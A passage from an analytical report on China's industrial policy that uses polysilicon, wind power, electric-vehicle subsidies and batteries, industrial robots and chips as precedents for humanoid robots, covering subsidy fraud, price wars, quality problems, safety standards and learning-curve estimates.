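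The government has since turned to rules that don't require firms to agree. New limits on energy use, due to take effect in January 2027, should force out the least efficient plants, and the solar industry now has a shared method of calculating costs. In August 2026 eight polysilicon makers promised not to sell below the cost this method gives, according to Zhang (2026), *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, in the state-run Global Times. The market then went a week without any new transactions, according to Willis (2026), *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*.

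The promise did not settle how much producers would make. *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026) reports that eight major producers met behind closed doors in Hangzhou on 11 October to discuss production cuts. Later that month, polysilicon stocks exceeded 560,000 tonnes, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). At about 2.1 grams of silicon per watt, that would make roughly 270 GW of panels, comparable to everything China installed in 2023.

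By late November OPIS put the polysilicon price at 40.1 yuan a kilogram, well above its summer level. But few buyers were paying it, and futures traded far below it, according to *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026). Traders apparently doubted that the price would last. After more than a year of intervention, officials had raised the quoted price, but producers were still negotiating how much to cut output.

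*Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), from the data firm Shanghai Metals Market, found that in the third quarter of 2026 panel exporters had become less willing to cut prices across the board, but buyers still had more bargaining power.

### Do cheaper panels fail more often?

Solar panel defects rose during the first glut. In May 2013 Todd Woody reported in *The New York Times* that STS Certified, a French testing company, had checked 215,000 panels at its Shanghai laboratory and found that the defect rate rose from 7.8 percent in 2011 to 13 percent in 2012. Prices collapsed in those years, and many makers were close to bankruptcy.

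The most detailed evidence about the second glut comes from Kiwa PVEL, a California laboratory that tests panels for buyers and investors. Its tests are harsher than those for standard certification. For example, it puts panels through 600 cycles of heating and cooling, compared with 200 for certification. It tests each bill of materials (the combination of glass, frame, cells and other parts) separately, because manufacturers can sell quite different panels under the same model name.

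In Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026), 87 percent of manufacturers had at least one test failure, up from 83 percent a year earlier. The share of bills of materials with at least one failure rose from 59 to 61 percent. Both shares are the highest on record. Failure rates for individual tests also rose, partly because the laboratory changed how it calculates them. It now divides failures by the number of designs that took each test, rather than by all designs in the scorecard (Kiwa PVEL, *Exploring the Rise of PV Module Failures and Their Potential Causes*, 2026).

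Broken glass was the most common problem, and it is closely tied to how much material a panel contains. Simulated hail 45 millimetres wide broke 61 percent of panels with two 2-millimetre sheets of glass, but only 7 percent of those with thicker glass. Among panels of 2.5 to 3 square metres, breakage in the mechanical stress tests rose from 6.9 to 17.9 percent when the frame was thinner than 35 millimetres. Thinner frames and glass save money, but buyers who compare prices per watt will not see the difference in durability until panels break.

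Delamination, in which the bonded layers of a panel come apart, is more worrying for safety. The share of manufacturers with a delamination failure tripled in a year to 45 percent. Bubbles at the edge of a panel can shorten the insulating gap that keeps current away from the frame. In two of the designs tested, the gap shrank from the required minimum of 10.4 millimetres to zero. A conference poster by Kiwa PVEL (2026) mentions a panel in the field whose gap was too small, which led to arcing and a fire.

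Panels got better in other ways during the same price war. The share of designs that lost less than 2 percent of their power after the heating and cooling test rose from 71 to 83 percent. Typical losses from ultraviolet light fell, and panels produced more energy. Firms improved power, which customers measure and pay for, while robustness got worse.

Factory inspections show similar trends but also point to other causes. A record 3.36 percent of panels failed inspection before shipping in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Kiwa PI Berlin*, a summary of a report by Kiwa PVEL's sister company. The sister company's analysts mainly blamed uncertainty over American policy, which encouraged manufacturers to open plants in new countries, where defect rates are higher at first. Another inspection company, Intertek CEA, found the most critical problems in American factories that were just starting up,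 according to PV Tech's *70% of solar PV factories show 'major' defects*.

The price war seems to have contributed to quality problems. Kiwa PI Berlin audited 85 factories in 2025 and rated only 5 percent "excellent", and its report links Chinese firms' cost-cutting to the loss of skilled production staff (PV Tech, *'Clear and concerning' rise in PV module defects*). In an older round of audits, 8.2 percent of manufacturers earned the top rating (PV Tech, *PI Berlin dispels long-held views on solar panel quality*), though the two groups of factories may differ too much for a direct comparison. No manufacturer in the older round with more than 3 GW of annual capacity had a poor rating, which suggests that a shakeout could raise quality if the larger firms survive.

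In August 2025 six Chinese central agencies told solar companies to stop cutting back on quality control and to stop a cruder form of cheating, inflating panels' power ratings. The instruction shows that inflated ratings were common enough to concern officials, but not how many panels fell short.

There is moderate evidence that falling prices reduced panel quality. Failure rates rose in both gluts, and in the second the failures were concentrated in panels with less glass and thinner frames. But panels also became larger, production moved to new countries, and Kiwa PVEL's sample includes manufacturers from India, the United States and elsewhere as well as China. Nobody has isolated the effect of price by following the same factories through a price war.

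### Wind power: counting turbines instead of electricity

The government's 2007 renewable energy plan required renewables other than hydropower to make up 3 percent of large power companies' generating capacity by 2010 and 8 percent by 2020. Because the quota was based on capacity, a turbine counted whether or not it produced electricity. Wind farms also earned money for each unit of electricity they sold, but the state-owned companies that built most of them had to meet the quota regardless. The fastest way to meet it was to build cheap turbines in windy regions far from the cities that needed the power.

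China built wind turbines faster than it connected them to the grid. At the end of 2010 it had about 45 GW of turbines, but only about 31 GW were connected. The rest still needed power lines or tests. Even connected turbines often stood idle because the grid could not carry or use their output. In 2012 China wasted about 17 percent of the wind power it could have generated.

The rush also affected safety. A short circuit on the grid makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and a turbine switches itself off during the dip unless it has "low-voltage ride-through" equipment. State Grid, the largest grid company, required this equipment in its own technical rules in 2009, but many wind farms went without it because it cost money and nobody enforced the rule.

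On 24 February 2011 a cable connection failed at a wind farm in Jiuquan, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, where the government was building a very large wind power base. The voltage dipped and hundreds of turbines shut down. Equipment that supported the voltage kept running and pushed it too high, which shut down hundreds more. The grid lost 598 turbines and 840 megawatts, roughly the output of a large coal-fired unit. On 17 April a similar fault in the same area disconnected 702 turbines and about 1,000 megawatts.

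Regulators then ordered existing wind farms to install ride-through equipment, and in December 2011 the government published a national standard for connecting wind farms to the grid. It required turbines to stay online for 0.625 seconds when the voltage fell to a fifth of its normal level. The standard was coded GB/T, which marks Chinese national standards as recommended, rather than GB, which marks them as legally binding. In practice wind farms had to comply, because they could not otherwise connect to the grid and sell their power.

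The technical solution existed before the accidents, but companies adopted it only after a visible failure and once the grid company could refuse wind farms access to the market. Humanoid robots don't need a grid connection, so a voluntary standard for them would have to be enforced another way, such as through conditions set by public buyers or insurers.

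## Electric cars and batteries: fraud, fires and the price war

Wang Xingxing of Unitree likens robots today to electric cars a decade ago, around 2016. China had overtaken the United States as the largest market for electric cars the year before, and its finance ministry was investigating 90 manufacturers for subsidy fraud. China's electric car industry went on to lead the world, but it had battery fires along the way, and in late 2026 it was still in a price war that had begun almost four years earlier.

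### Paying for each car sold

The Chinese government spent $230.9 billion on electric cars from 2009 to 2023, according to *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The figure includes plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles, which Chinese officials group with battery-electric cars as "new energy vehicles". Most of the money went to purchase rebates and an exemption from the 10 percent sales tax, and the rest went to charging stations, research programmes and government purchases of vehicles. The government ended the national rebate at the start of 2023 but kept the tax exemption.

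The estimate could be too high or too low. CSIS valued the tax exemption at $39.6 billion in 2023, while the Chinese tax office reported $17.2 billion. Using the official number cuts total support that year from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion. But the estimate also leaves out cheap land and credit, subsidies to battery makers and the stakes that local governments bought in carmakers. The city of Hefei, for example, invested 5 billion yuan in the carmaker NIO in 2020 for 17 percent of its core business, and sold most of its holding in 2022. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported $809 million in subsidies in 2023, ten times as much as in 2018.

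Government support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, as sales grew faster than spending. Chinese firms made a couple of thousand new energy vehicles in 2009 and about 330,000 in 2015. By the end of 2025 more than 40 million were on Chinese roads, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. New energy vehicles made up 61 percent of the passenger cars sold in China in the first eleven days of October 2026.

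The money also drew in many manufacturers. Around 500 electric-car makers were registered in 2019, according to press reports, though many never sold a car. CSIS counted 200 producers in 2024 and found very few were profitable.

### Buses that nobody had finished

The central government paid the rebate to the manufacturer, which was supposed to pass it on as a lower price. Under its 2016 subsidy schedule, the rebate was at most 55,000 yuan for an electric car and could reach 500,000 yuan for an electric bus 10 to 12 metres long. Local governments often added a matching subsidy.

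Officials checked a manufacturer's claimed sales against the number of vehicle licences issued. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation's *Adjustment to Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles in China* (2017), some firms bribed local registration offices for licences without building the vehicles. This was harder with private cars because owners register those themselves, so fraud was easiest with buses and other fleet vehicles, which also earned the largest subsidies.

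In September 2016 the finance ministry named five bus makers as typical cases of subsidy fraud. *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* (Li, 2016) reported that together they had obtained 1.01 billion yuan, or about 285,000 yuan per vehicle, for 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold. The worst offender, Gemsea Coach of Suzhou, had faked documents for 1,131 vehicles and lost its production licence, according to Bloomberg's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016). The other four had to return the money and pay a fine equal to half the amount. One of them, Higer, had claimed 519 million yuan for 1,683 buses that it registered in 2015 but had not finished by the end of the year, Huanqiu reported.

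Other firms built real vehicles but fitted batteries that did not match what they had declared. The carmaker Lifan fitted 1,353 cars with fewer battery cells than declared and 1,328 with cells from a different supplier. Some cars had both faults, so 2,395 in total were ineligible for subsidies, and Lifan had claimed 114 million yuan for them. The bus maker Hengtong installed smaller batteries than declared in 1,176 vehicles, according to Huanqiu's report on both cases. The ministry fined firms 30 percent of the sum in question for this offence, compared with 50 percent for vehicles that did not exist.

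Estimates of the total fraud vary widely. *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (Pan, 2017) reports that the government had recovered 2.3 billion yuan by March 2017 and that its investigation had put the fraud at about 10 billion. These sums equal 7 and 30 percent of the 33.4 billion yuan in central subsidies from 2009 to 2015.

Many vehicles that firms had actually built and sold were hardly used. A state audit of 35,500 vehicles bought by 16 firms found 2,200 standing idle and 17,200 driven less than 3,000 km a year (Wang, 2017, *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b*). More than half of these vehicles therefore counted as sales but were barely deployed.

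From January 2017 the government paid subsidies only after local officials had verified a sale with invoices and registration papers. Vehicles not owned by private individuals also had to cover 30,000 km before the manufacturer got the money. Every new vehicle had to carry a monitoring device that transmitted data in real time. Local subsidies could no longer exceed half the national amount, and a firm that committed fraud could lose its right to make vehicles. By 2019 the distance requirement was 20,000 km within two years of registration, according to Huajin Securities' (2019) reprint of that year's notice.

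After the reform, sales of new energy vehicles fell to 5,682 in January 2017, down 74 percent from a year earlier, as buyers and manufacturers waited to learn which models would qualify for subsidies. Lower subsidies also contributed, so the drop does not reliably measure how many earlier sales had been fake. Sales recovered later that year.

The 2016 fraud is a warning for humanoids because their main early customers are also local governments and state-owned firms. Buyers that must deploy robots within the year have little reason to check whether the delivered robots work. One possible remedy is a version of the distance rule based on hours of operation, which a robot can log as easily as a bus can log its kilometres.

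### Paying for range and energy density

A second problem came from subsidies that firms claimed honestly. In 2016 a battery car qualified for a subsidy of 25,000 yuan if it could drive 100 km on a charge, 45,000 at 150 km and 55,000 at 250 km. From 2017 the payment also depended on energy density, the amount of energy a battery pack holds per kilogram. The government raised the thresholds almost every year to stop subsidizing outdated technology.

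| Year | Minimum range | Minimum energy density (watt-hours per kg) | Payment multiplier for energy density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 km | none | none |
| 2017 | 100 km | 90 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 2018 | 150 km | 105 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 2019 | 250 km | 125 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 2020 | 300 km | 125 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The incentive to use denser batteries was strongest under the rules of February 2018, which Huanqiu summarised at the time. A car with a base payment of 40,000 yuan received 24,000 yuan if its pack stored 110 watt-hours per kilogram and 48,000 yuan if it stored 160.

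Carmakers could choose between two main families of lithium-ion battery. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells are cheaper and more stable when hot, but they store less energy per kilogram. Nickel-based cells store more, though if one overheats, its positive electrode can release oxygen, which feeds a fire. The heat can then set off neighbouring cells, a process engineers call thermal propagation. The subsidy formula rewarded energy density but not stability, which favoured nickel-based cells.

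LFP cells rose from 6 percent of the world market in 2020 to 40 percent in 2023, as this account would predict, according to figures cited in *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). By 2020 the incentive to use denser batteries had shrunk. The base payment for a battery car that year was at most 22,500 yuan, and moving from the lowest energy-density band to the highest added at most 4,950 yuan, even with the top bonus for low energy use. But LFP packs also improved in these years, and their lower cost mattered more as subsidies fell. The subsidy formula probably delayed the return to LFP, though the market shares can't show by how much.

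### What the fires can prove

Chinese fire officials counted 640 fires in new energy vehicles in the first quarter of 2022, 32 percent more than a year earlier. The number of these vehicles on the road grew by more than half over the same period, so the rate per vehicle probably fell.

In June 2019 NIO recalled 4,803 cars after several had caught fire. The company traced the fault to the battery cover, which could pinch a cable inside the battery and might cause a short circuit. This design error could happen with any battery chemistry, although a nickel-based cell is harder to contain once it fails. Reviews of cars that burned in 2019 found that most had nickel-based batteries, but so did most new electric passenger cars at the time.

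The chemistry makes a link between the subsidy formula and fires plausible, but this evidence does not establish that the formula caused them. A convincing test would compare fire rates for the two chemistries in cars of similar age and use, and check whether cars designed for the higher payment bands caught fire more often. The government acted as if it took the risk seriously. In March 2019 it said it would suspend or cancel subsidies for models whose quality defects had caused serious accidents. It also stopped raising the top energy-density threshold, which the broker Caitong Securities (2019) read as a more sober attitude to technical progress.

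China's first mandatory safety standards for electric vehicles and their batteries took effect on 1 January 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *China* notice. The government had by then been subsidising the vehicles for almost twelve years. In the key test for battery packs, engineers force one cell to overheat. Under the 2020 standard, GB 38031-2020, a pack could catch fire and still pass if it gave a warning five minutes beforehand, enough time for people to get out.

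The revised standard, GB 38031-2025, came into force on 1 July 2026. The pack must now neither burn nor explode, and it must be able to give a warning for an hour after the driver parks and switches off the car. The standard also adds two tests. In one, an object strikes the underside of the pack with 150 joules of energy, to imitate a stone or a kerb. The other checks that the battery is still safe after many fast-charging cycles, a test that some battery companies had argued was unnecessary.

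Liu Guibin, a senior engineer who helps run the committee responsible for the standard, told China Automotive News that the 2020 version reflected manufacturing from 2016 to 2018, while the new one reflects the better cells and packs made since 2021. In a February 2025 survey of 36 car and battery companies, 78 percent already had the technology to pass the fire test. The government therefore made the requirement binding only once most of the firms surveyed could meet it, so its main effect is to force the rest to catch up.

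Liu also pointed out that the standard tests samples that manufacturers submit to a laboratory. The safety of a car on the road depends on how consistently the factory builds its packs and how the owner treats them. The newspaper added that cost-cutting under severe involution, or self-defeating competition, made it hard for some firms to put safety first. A companion standard that took effect on the same day requires a physical switch that cuts the high-voltage circuit in one action. Earlier cars had relied on software for this. Rescuers had sometimes found that the doors would not open after a crash.

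### How much cheaper batteries owe to experience

Battery costs fell by more than 90 percent in about a decade while regulators were catching up. This is the best evidence in any of these sectors on how much of a price fall comes from production experience. The economists Barwick and Zahur, who also worked on the shipbuilding study, studied the decline with Hyuk-soo Kwon and Shanjun Li.

Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues estimated them from electric car prices. They used sales from 2013 to 2020 in thirteen countries, which covered over 95 percent of the world market. They estimated how strongly buyers react to price, which shows the profit margin each carmaker could charge. They then used a model of bargaining between carmakers and battery suppliers to split the remaining cost into the battery and the rest of the car.

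The part of battery cost that depends on experience follows Wright's learning curve, based on the supplier's own cumulative output rather than the whole industry's.

An efficient firm sells more and so gains experience faster, which could make experience appear to lower costs more than it does. The economists therefore used differences in experience that came from government policy. A supplier whose customers sold cars in a country with generous subsidies got more orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. If experience lowers costs, that supplier's costs should have fallen faster than those of other suppliers.

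The estimated learning rate depends heavily on what else the model includes. It is 13 percent with experience as the main explanation, about 9 percent after allowing for industry-wide technical progress, and 7.5 percent after also allowing for plant size and carmakers' own experience. Barwick and colleagues later revised the last figure to 9.2 percent. Industry studies that only plot price against output usually report 20 to 28 percent, because they attribute improvements with other causes to experience.

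*It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports revised results in which learning by doing accounts for 42 percent of the fall in battery costs and industry-wide technology for 34 percent. Changes in chemistry, materials prices and factory size explain the rest. The first version of the results put learning at 35.5 percent and technology at 39.9 percent. Each therefore explains roughly a third to two fifths of the fall, and the study doesn't firmly establish which contributed more.

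The study does not assign policy a separate share of the cost reduction, because subsidies lowered costs by raising sales, which sped up learning. In the model, subsidies alone would have raised sales of electric cars in the thirteen countries by 27.9 percent, and learning alone by 95 percent. Together they raised sales by 204 percent, because each extra car made the next one cheaper. China's $22.27 billion in purchase subsidies produced $32.27 billion in gains for consumers and firms after subtracting the cost of the subsidies, and almost all of those gains were in China. Without learning, the gains would have been about a fifth as large.

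From 2016 to 2019 China also limited subsidies to cars whose batteries came from government-approved suppliers, all of them domestic. This shifted orders to firms that were more expensive at the time. In 2014 the leading Chinese suppliers' batteries cost about $750 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $650 in South Korea and $550 in Japan. The Chinese firms matched Korean costs by 2018 and Japanese costs by 2020. The rule raised Chinese suppliers' profits by $3.17 billion and cost Chinese consumers $0.80 billion through higher car prices. If China had introduced the rule five years later, when foreign firms were further ahead and there was less left to learn, its losses would have exceeded its gains.

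Little of this learning passed between companies. A rival's output in the same country added about 4.4 percent as much to a firm's learning as the firm's own output did, although that estimate is imprecise. If the same holds for robots, a hundred small makers will cut costs more slowly than a few large ones with the same total output. In solar, patenting did spread to neighbouring cities, but patents measure invention rather than skill on the factory floor.

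These costs are inferred, and the data end in 2020. The economists checked their estimates against industry reports and trade prices, and the learning rate hardly changed when they varied their assumptions about how carmakers and suppliers bargain. The benefit to buyers is clearer. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates that cheaper batteries alone cut the extra cost of making an electric car rather than a petrol one by about 63 percent between 2015 and 2024.

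If experience alone lowered the cost of humanoids, by 9.2 percent with each doubling of output, output would have to grow about 700-fold to bring a 400,000-yuan robot down to 160,000 yuan. Batteries got cheaper much faster because technology improved at the same time. Using the steeper battery curve to forecast robot costs means assuming that robot technology will improve just as quickly.

### The price war

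Tesla cut its prices in China in January 2023, days after the national rebate ended, and other makers followed. They had built far more capacity than they could use. In 2023 China's battery factories used less than 40 percent of their maximum output, according to International Energy Agency figures that CSIS quotes.

Carmakers passed part of the cost on to their suppliers by paying them late. In June 2025 the largest carmakers promised to pay within 60 days. The official campaign against below-cost sales came next, followed by the cost rules of September 2026.

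Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, reports that by October 2026 the price war was cooling and parts suppliers were under less pressure. Carmakers' profits do not show the same improvement. The industry association said in July that carmakers earned about 1,500 yuan on a 100,000-yuan car, and rising raw material costs left them little room for further price cuts (Ren, 2026, *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers' profit margins, price war plans*). The car industry as a whole, including petrol cars, had a profit margin of 3.3 percent in the first three quarters and 1.4 percent in September, the lowest month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars*.

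Demand was also shrinking. Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026) reported that retail sales of passenger cars in the first eleven days of October were 24 percent lower than a year earlier. They were down 25 percent in November, when Tesla became the first maker to extend its incentives to the end of December, according to Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026). Buyers had been paying half the sales tax since January, which may explain part of the fall. With sales dropping this fast, a ban on deep discounts can slow the price war but will not make weak firms profitable.

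Firms have still been slow to leave the market. CSIS attributes this partly to founders who believe they can outlast their rivals, and partly to support that lasts too long and reaches too many companies. Success abroad also helps the stronger firms survive. Chinese makers have 61 percent of the global market for new energy vehicles, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *Price wars and survival*, though foreign tariffs now limit some of their exports.

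The price war may be a harder test of the new battery standard than any laboratory test. Unlike the solar firms that thinned their glass and frames, carmakers face a binding rule, but it took effect in a year of record-low margins. Whether carmakers comply will depend on how often inspectors test packs from ordinary production, not just the samples that firms choose to submit.

### What robots inherit

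The car industry gives robot makers a supply of cheap motors, battery cells, cameras and other sensors, along with engineers and suppliers who know how to make them in large numbers. Newcomers to carmaking have already used such a base. Electric motors are simpler to master than petrol engines, and CSIS argues that this let technology companies enter the car business. Xiaomi, a phone maker, launched its first car in March 2024 and took a reported 100,000 orders within a day.

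Cheaper batteries will lower the price of a humanoid less than the price of a car, because a humanoid carries about 2 kilowatt-hours of battery and a family car about 60. Even at $200 per kilowatt-hour, a price batteries had fallen below by 2020, a humanoid's cells would cost $400, less than 1 percent of the price of a 400,000-yuan robot, so further falls in battery prices will barely matter. Car suppliers' skills are more valuable to robot makers, but if learning mostly stays inside the firm that did the work, robot makers will benefit mainly where car suppliers themselves start making robot parts. Thin margins in the car business give those suppliers a reason to do so.

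The battery safety rules in GB 38031-2025 cover electric vehicle batteries, so a robot maker can buy the same cells and build them into a pack that does not have to pass the standard's fire test.

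## Industrial robots and computer chips: slower progress at the high end

Humanoid makers can draw on China's experience with industrial robots as well as cars. Industrial robots are the programmable arms that weld, lift and assemble in factories. China has supported this industry for more than a decade, and has spent far more on computer chips. Output grew quickly in both industries, but Chinese firms have taken much longer to match foreign rivals on the most demanding products.

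### Hundreds of firms making simple robots

Local subsidies for robots spread after December 2013, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued guidelines for developing the industry. Some cities helped factories buy robots. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, set aside 200 million yuan a year to replace workers with machines. Other cities supported robot makers. By March 2017, more than 20 provinces and cities treated robotics as a key industry, and more than 40 robot parks were open or under construction (Fan, 2017, *Govt mulls new steps in robotics industry*).

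Robot sales in China grew by an average of 35.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, according to *China Robot (CR) certification*, a brochure from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Foreign makers supplied most of the robots. Hu, of the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES Research, estimated that local robots met 26.7 percent of Chinese demand in 2015. An article on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes translated journalism, put domestic makers' sales at only 2.1 billion yuan, or 15 percent of the market. That was an average of less than 3 million yuan for each of about 800 firms.

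In 2016 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, warned of low quality, overinvestment and duplication in China's robot industry. Zuo reports in *China's robot industry 'plagued by low quality, overinvestment and too much duplication'* that more than 60 percent of the roughly 22,000 industrial robots Chinese firms made in 2015 were low-end models. Many of the firms were contract manufacturers or assemblers of simple handling machines. China Daily's *Industry regulator wants moderate development in robotics* (2016) gives the ministry's figures. Worldcrunch reported that people in the industry also suspected some firms of faking production capacity and claiming subsidies fraudulently. These were only suspicions, whereas the finance ministry had documented the fraud by bus makers.

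The expansion continued despite the warning. Factories in China made 72,400 industrial robots in 2016, a third more than the year before. That was an average of at most about 90 for each of the country's 800-plus robotics firms. In March 2017, Xin was still warning of "the overcapacity of low-end products," according to Xinhua (2017).

### Entry conditions and the CR mark

Officials responded with a certificate for robots and a set of conditions for firms. Gao (2016) reported for Xinhua that China's standards for robots and for testing them were out of date or missing. In November 2016 four government agencies, including MIIT and the NDRC, launched the China Robot (CR) mark. A laboratory tests a sample robot for safety, electromagnetic compatibility (whether its electronics disrupt other equipment or are disrupted by it), or both, and letters on the mark show which tests the robot passed.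 Some certificates also require a factory inspection, and the certifier can later suspend or withdraw a certificate.

TÜV Rheinland told manufacturers that the mark could also help them obtain national and local subsidies. The company sells certification, so it had a reason to overstate the benefits, but MIIT did include the mark in its entry conditions in late 2016.

The current version of those conditions, MIIT's *工业机器人行业规范条件（2024版）* (2024), took effect in August 2024. To qualify, a robot maker needs:

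- at least three years in the business and average annual revenue of at least 50 million yuan
- research spending of 3 to 5 percent of revenue, depending on its size
- a certified quality management system
- no major quality or safety accident in the past three years
- CR certification for its main products.

The revenue threshold alone is more than 16 times the average Worldcrunch reported for robot firms in the mid-2010s. But the conditions are guidance, and companies apply voluntarily. MIIT publishes a list of those that qualify, and firms not on it can still sell robots.

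Checks on listed firms rely partly on the firms themselves. The Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology asked companies already on the list to submit self-assessments with supporting documents, which local officials then reviewed (*广东省工业和信息化厅关于组织开展2025年工业机器人行业规范公告申报和自查工作的通知*, 2025).

The CR mark spread slowly among foreign makers. In February 2026 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB became the first multinational to seek it for its whole range, according to Zheng (2026), in *ABB 1st MNC to pursue, secure full CR portfolio certification in China*. Several ABB models had already passed, and the company hoped to certify more than 120 product types by the end of the year. Foreign firms had led the high end of the Chinese market for almost a decade without certifying their full ranges, so demanding customers evidently did not need the mark. It is probably more useful to little-known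 Chinese makers.

There is little evidence that either measure improved quality quickly. Chinese makers' share of the home market was 30 percent in 2020, barely above Hu's estimate for 2015. But market share is a poor indicator of quality, and a better test would compare failure and accident rates for certified and uncertified robots.

The group that runs the certification scheme plans to extend it to humanoids. Like the voluntary standard for wind farms, the certification will have little effect unless someone enforces it.

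### More robots than planned, fewer of them Chinese

In 2015 government advisers drew up a technology roadmap for *Made in China 2025*, the programme for upgrading Chinese manufacturing. Its goals for 2025 were annual sales of 260,000 industrial robots and a 70 percent home market share for Chinese brands. China easily beat the sales goal but missed the market share goal.

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's global association. That was 20 percent more than in 2024. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of them, or 55 percent.

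The number of robots in use grew just as fast, passing 1 million in 2021 and reaching 2,027,000 in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). These installations are a better measure of useful work than humanoid shipments because a factory usually buys an industrial robot for a specific job on a production line.

MERICS cites annual Chinese production of 556,000 industrial robots, over 200,000 more than Chinese factories installed in 2025. Exports account for part of the gap, and the two counts are probably also based on different definitions of an industrial robot.

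Most of the Chinese makers' gains came after 2020. Their share of the domestic market rose to 47 percent in 2023, according to China Daily, and to 57 percent in 2024, the first year they outsold foreign firms there. That year they supplied 85 percent of the robots in the metal and machinery industry and 59 percent in electronics, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*.

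Chinese makers' share then slipped in 2025, because their installations grew by 15 percent while those of foreign suppliers grew by 27 percent (Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026)). Carmakers, traditionally strong customers of foreign brands, bought 38 percent more robots that year, but metal and machinery firms, which mostly buy Chinese robots, bought 44 percent more. If Chinese makers had kept their 2024 share in every industry, their overall share would have been at least 56 percent, so foreign firms must have won back customers in at least one industry. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links the foreign gains to demand for high-end uses. A single year is too short to show a lasting reversal.

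The national robotics strategy of ten years ago, which IFR president Jane Heffner credits for China's success, explains only part of it. Sales were already growing by a third a year before the strategy began, and the domestic share hardly moved in its first five years. A more likely reason for the later jump is that Chinese factories making electric cars, batteries and solar panels were expanding quickly while foreign robot makers struggled with pandemic supply shortages. If so, subsidies to robot buyers in other industries may have helped robot makers as much as direct support did.

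### Precision takes longer

Chinese firms lead in cheap and mid-range robots, while ABB and the Japanese company Fanuc still dominate the high end, according to MERICS. A small calculation shows why precision is hard. A gearbox in a robot's shoulder that is off by one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, moves the tip of a two-metre arm by

2,000 mm × (1/60) × (π/180) ≈ 0.58 mm

That is too much for many assembly jobs, and errors in the other joints add to it. The gearbox also has to stay accurate through years of heavy loads. Makers therefore need good steel, fine grinding and long experience of how parts wear, and cheap land and credit do not supply that experience.

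Foreign firms also still dominate the supply of some key parts. Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. A Chinese ranking of strength in key robot components, which MERICS cites, gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B and the United States a C.

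Chinese makers are still improving. Robot exports rose 52 percent in 2025 to $1.74 billion, and China moved from a trade deficit in robots to a surplus, according to a Ministry of Commerce guide for exporters. The surplus shows foreign demand for Chinese robots, but it is weak evidence of whether buyers choose them for precision or price.

### The Big Fund and Wuhan Hongxin

Chips are a harder test of whether money can buy quality, because the government has spent so much on them. In September 2014 it set up a guidance fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies. It has bought stakes in chip factories, designers and equipment makers, including Semiconductor Manufacturing International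 Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for phones and computers.

Local governments backed their own projects. The best-known failure, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, started in November 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14- and 7-nanometre chips. (A lower number means a newer generation of chips, with more transistors in the same area.) The founders had no record in chipmaking, and the majority shareholder never paid in the capital it had promised. The local district government, which held 10 percent, did pay its share.

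In 2019 the company hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. That December it received a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. Within weeks it pledged the machine as collateral for a bank loan of about 580 million yuan. Construction stalled in 2020 for lack of money, and the district took over the company that November. Staff were told to leave in early 2021, and the factory never went into production.

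In October 2020 the NDRC blamed a wave of such projects on firms with no experience, technology or talent, and said it would hold local officials responsible for large losses. Firms crowded into chips much as they did into robots, but a failed chip factory costs far more than a failed robot assembler.

Corruption also reached the national programme. In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators announced inquiries into Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. Tsinghua Unigroup, the parent company of YMTC, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 after years of debt-funded acquisitions, and in May 2025 a court gave its former head, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. Nobody knows how much these cases slowed progress. YMTC became a strong memory maker despite its parent's collapse, and the government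 launched the fund's largest round two years after the first arrests.

### What money bought, and what export controls blocked

China's chip industry advanced most in mature chips, the 28-nanometre generation and older, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. The research firm TrendForce estimated that China had about 30 percent of the world's capacity to make them in 2023. Chinese chipmakers could still buy most of the equipment they needed for these chips from abroad.

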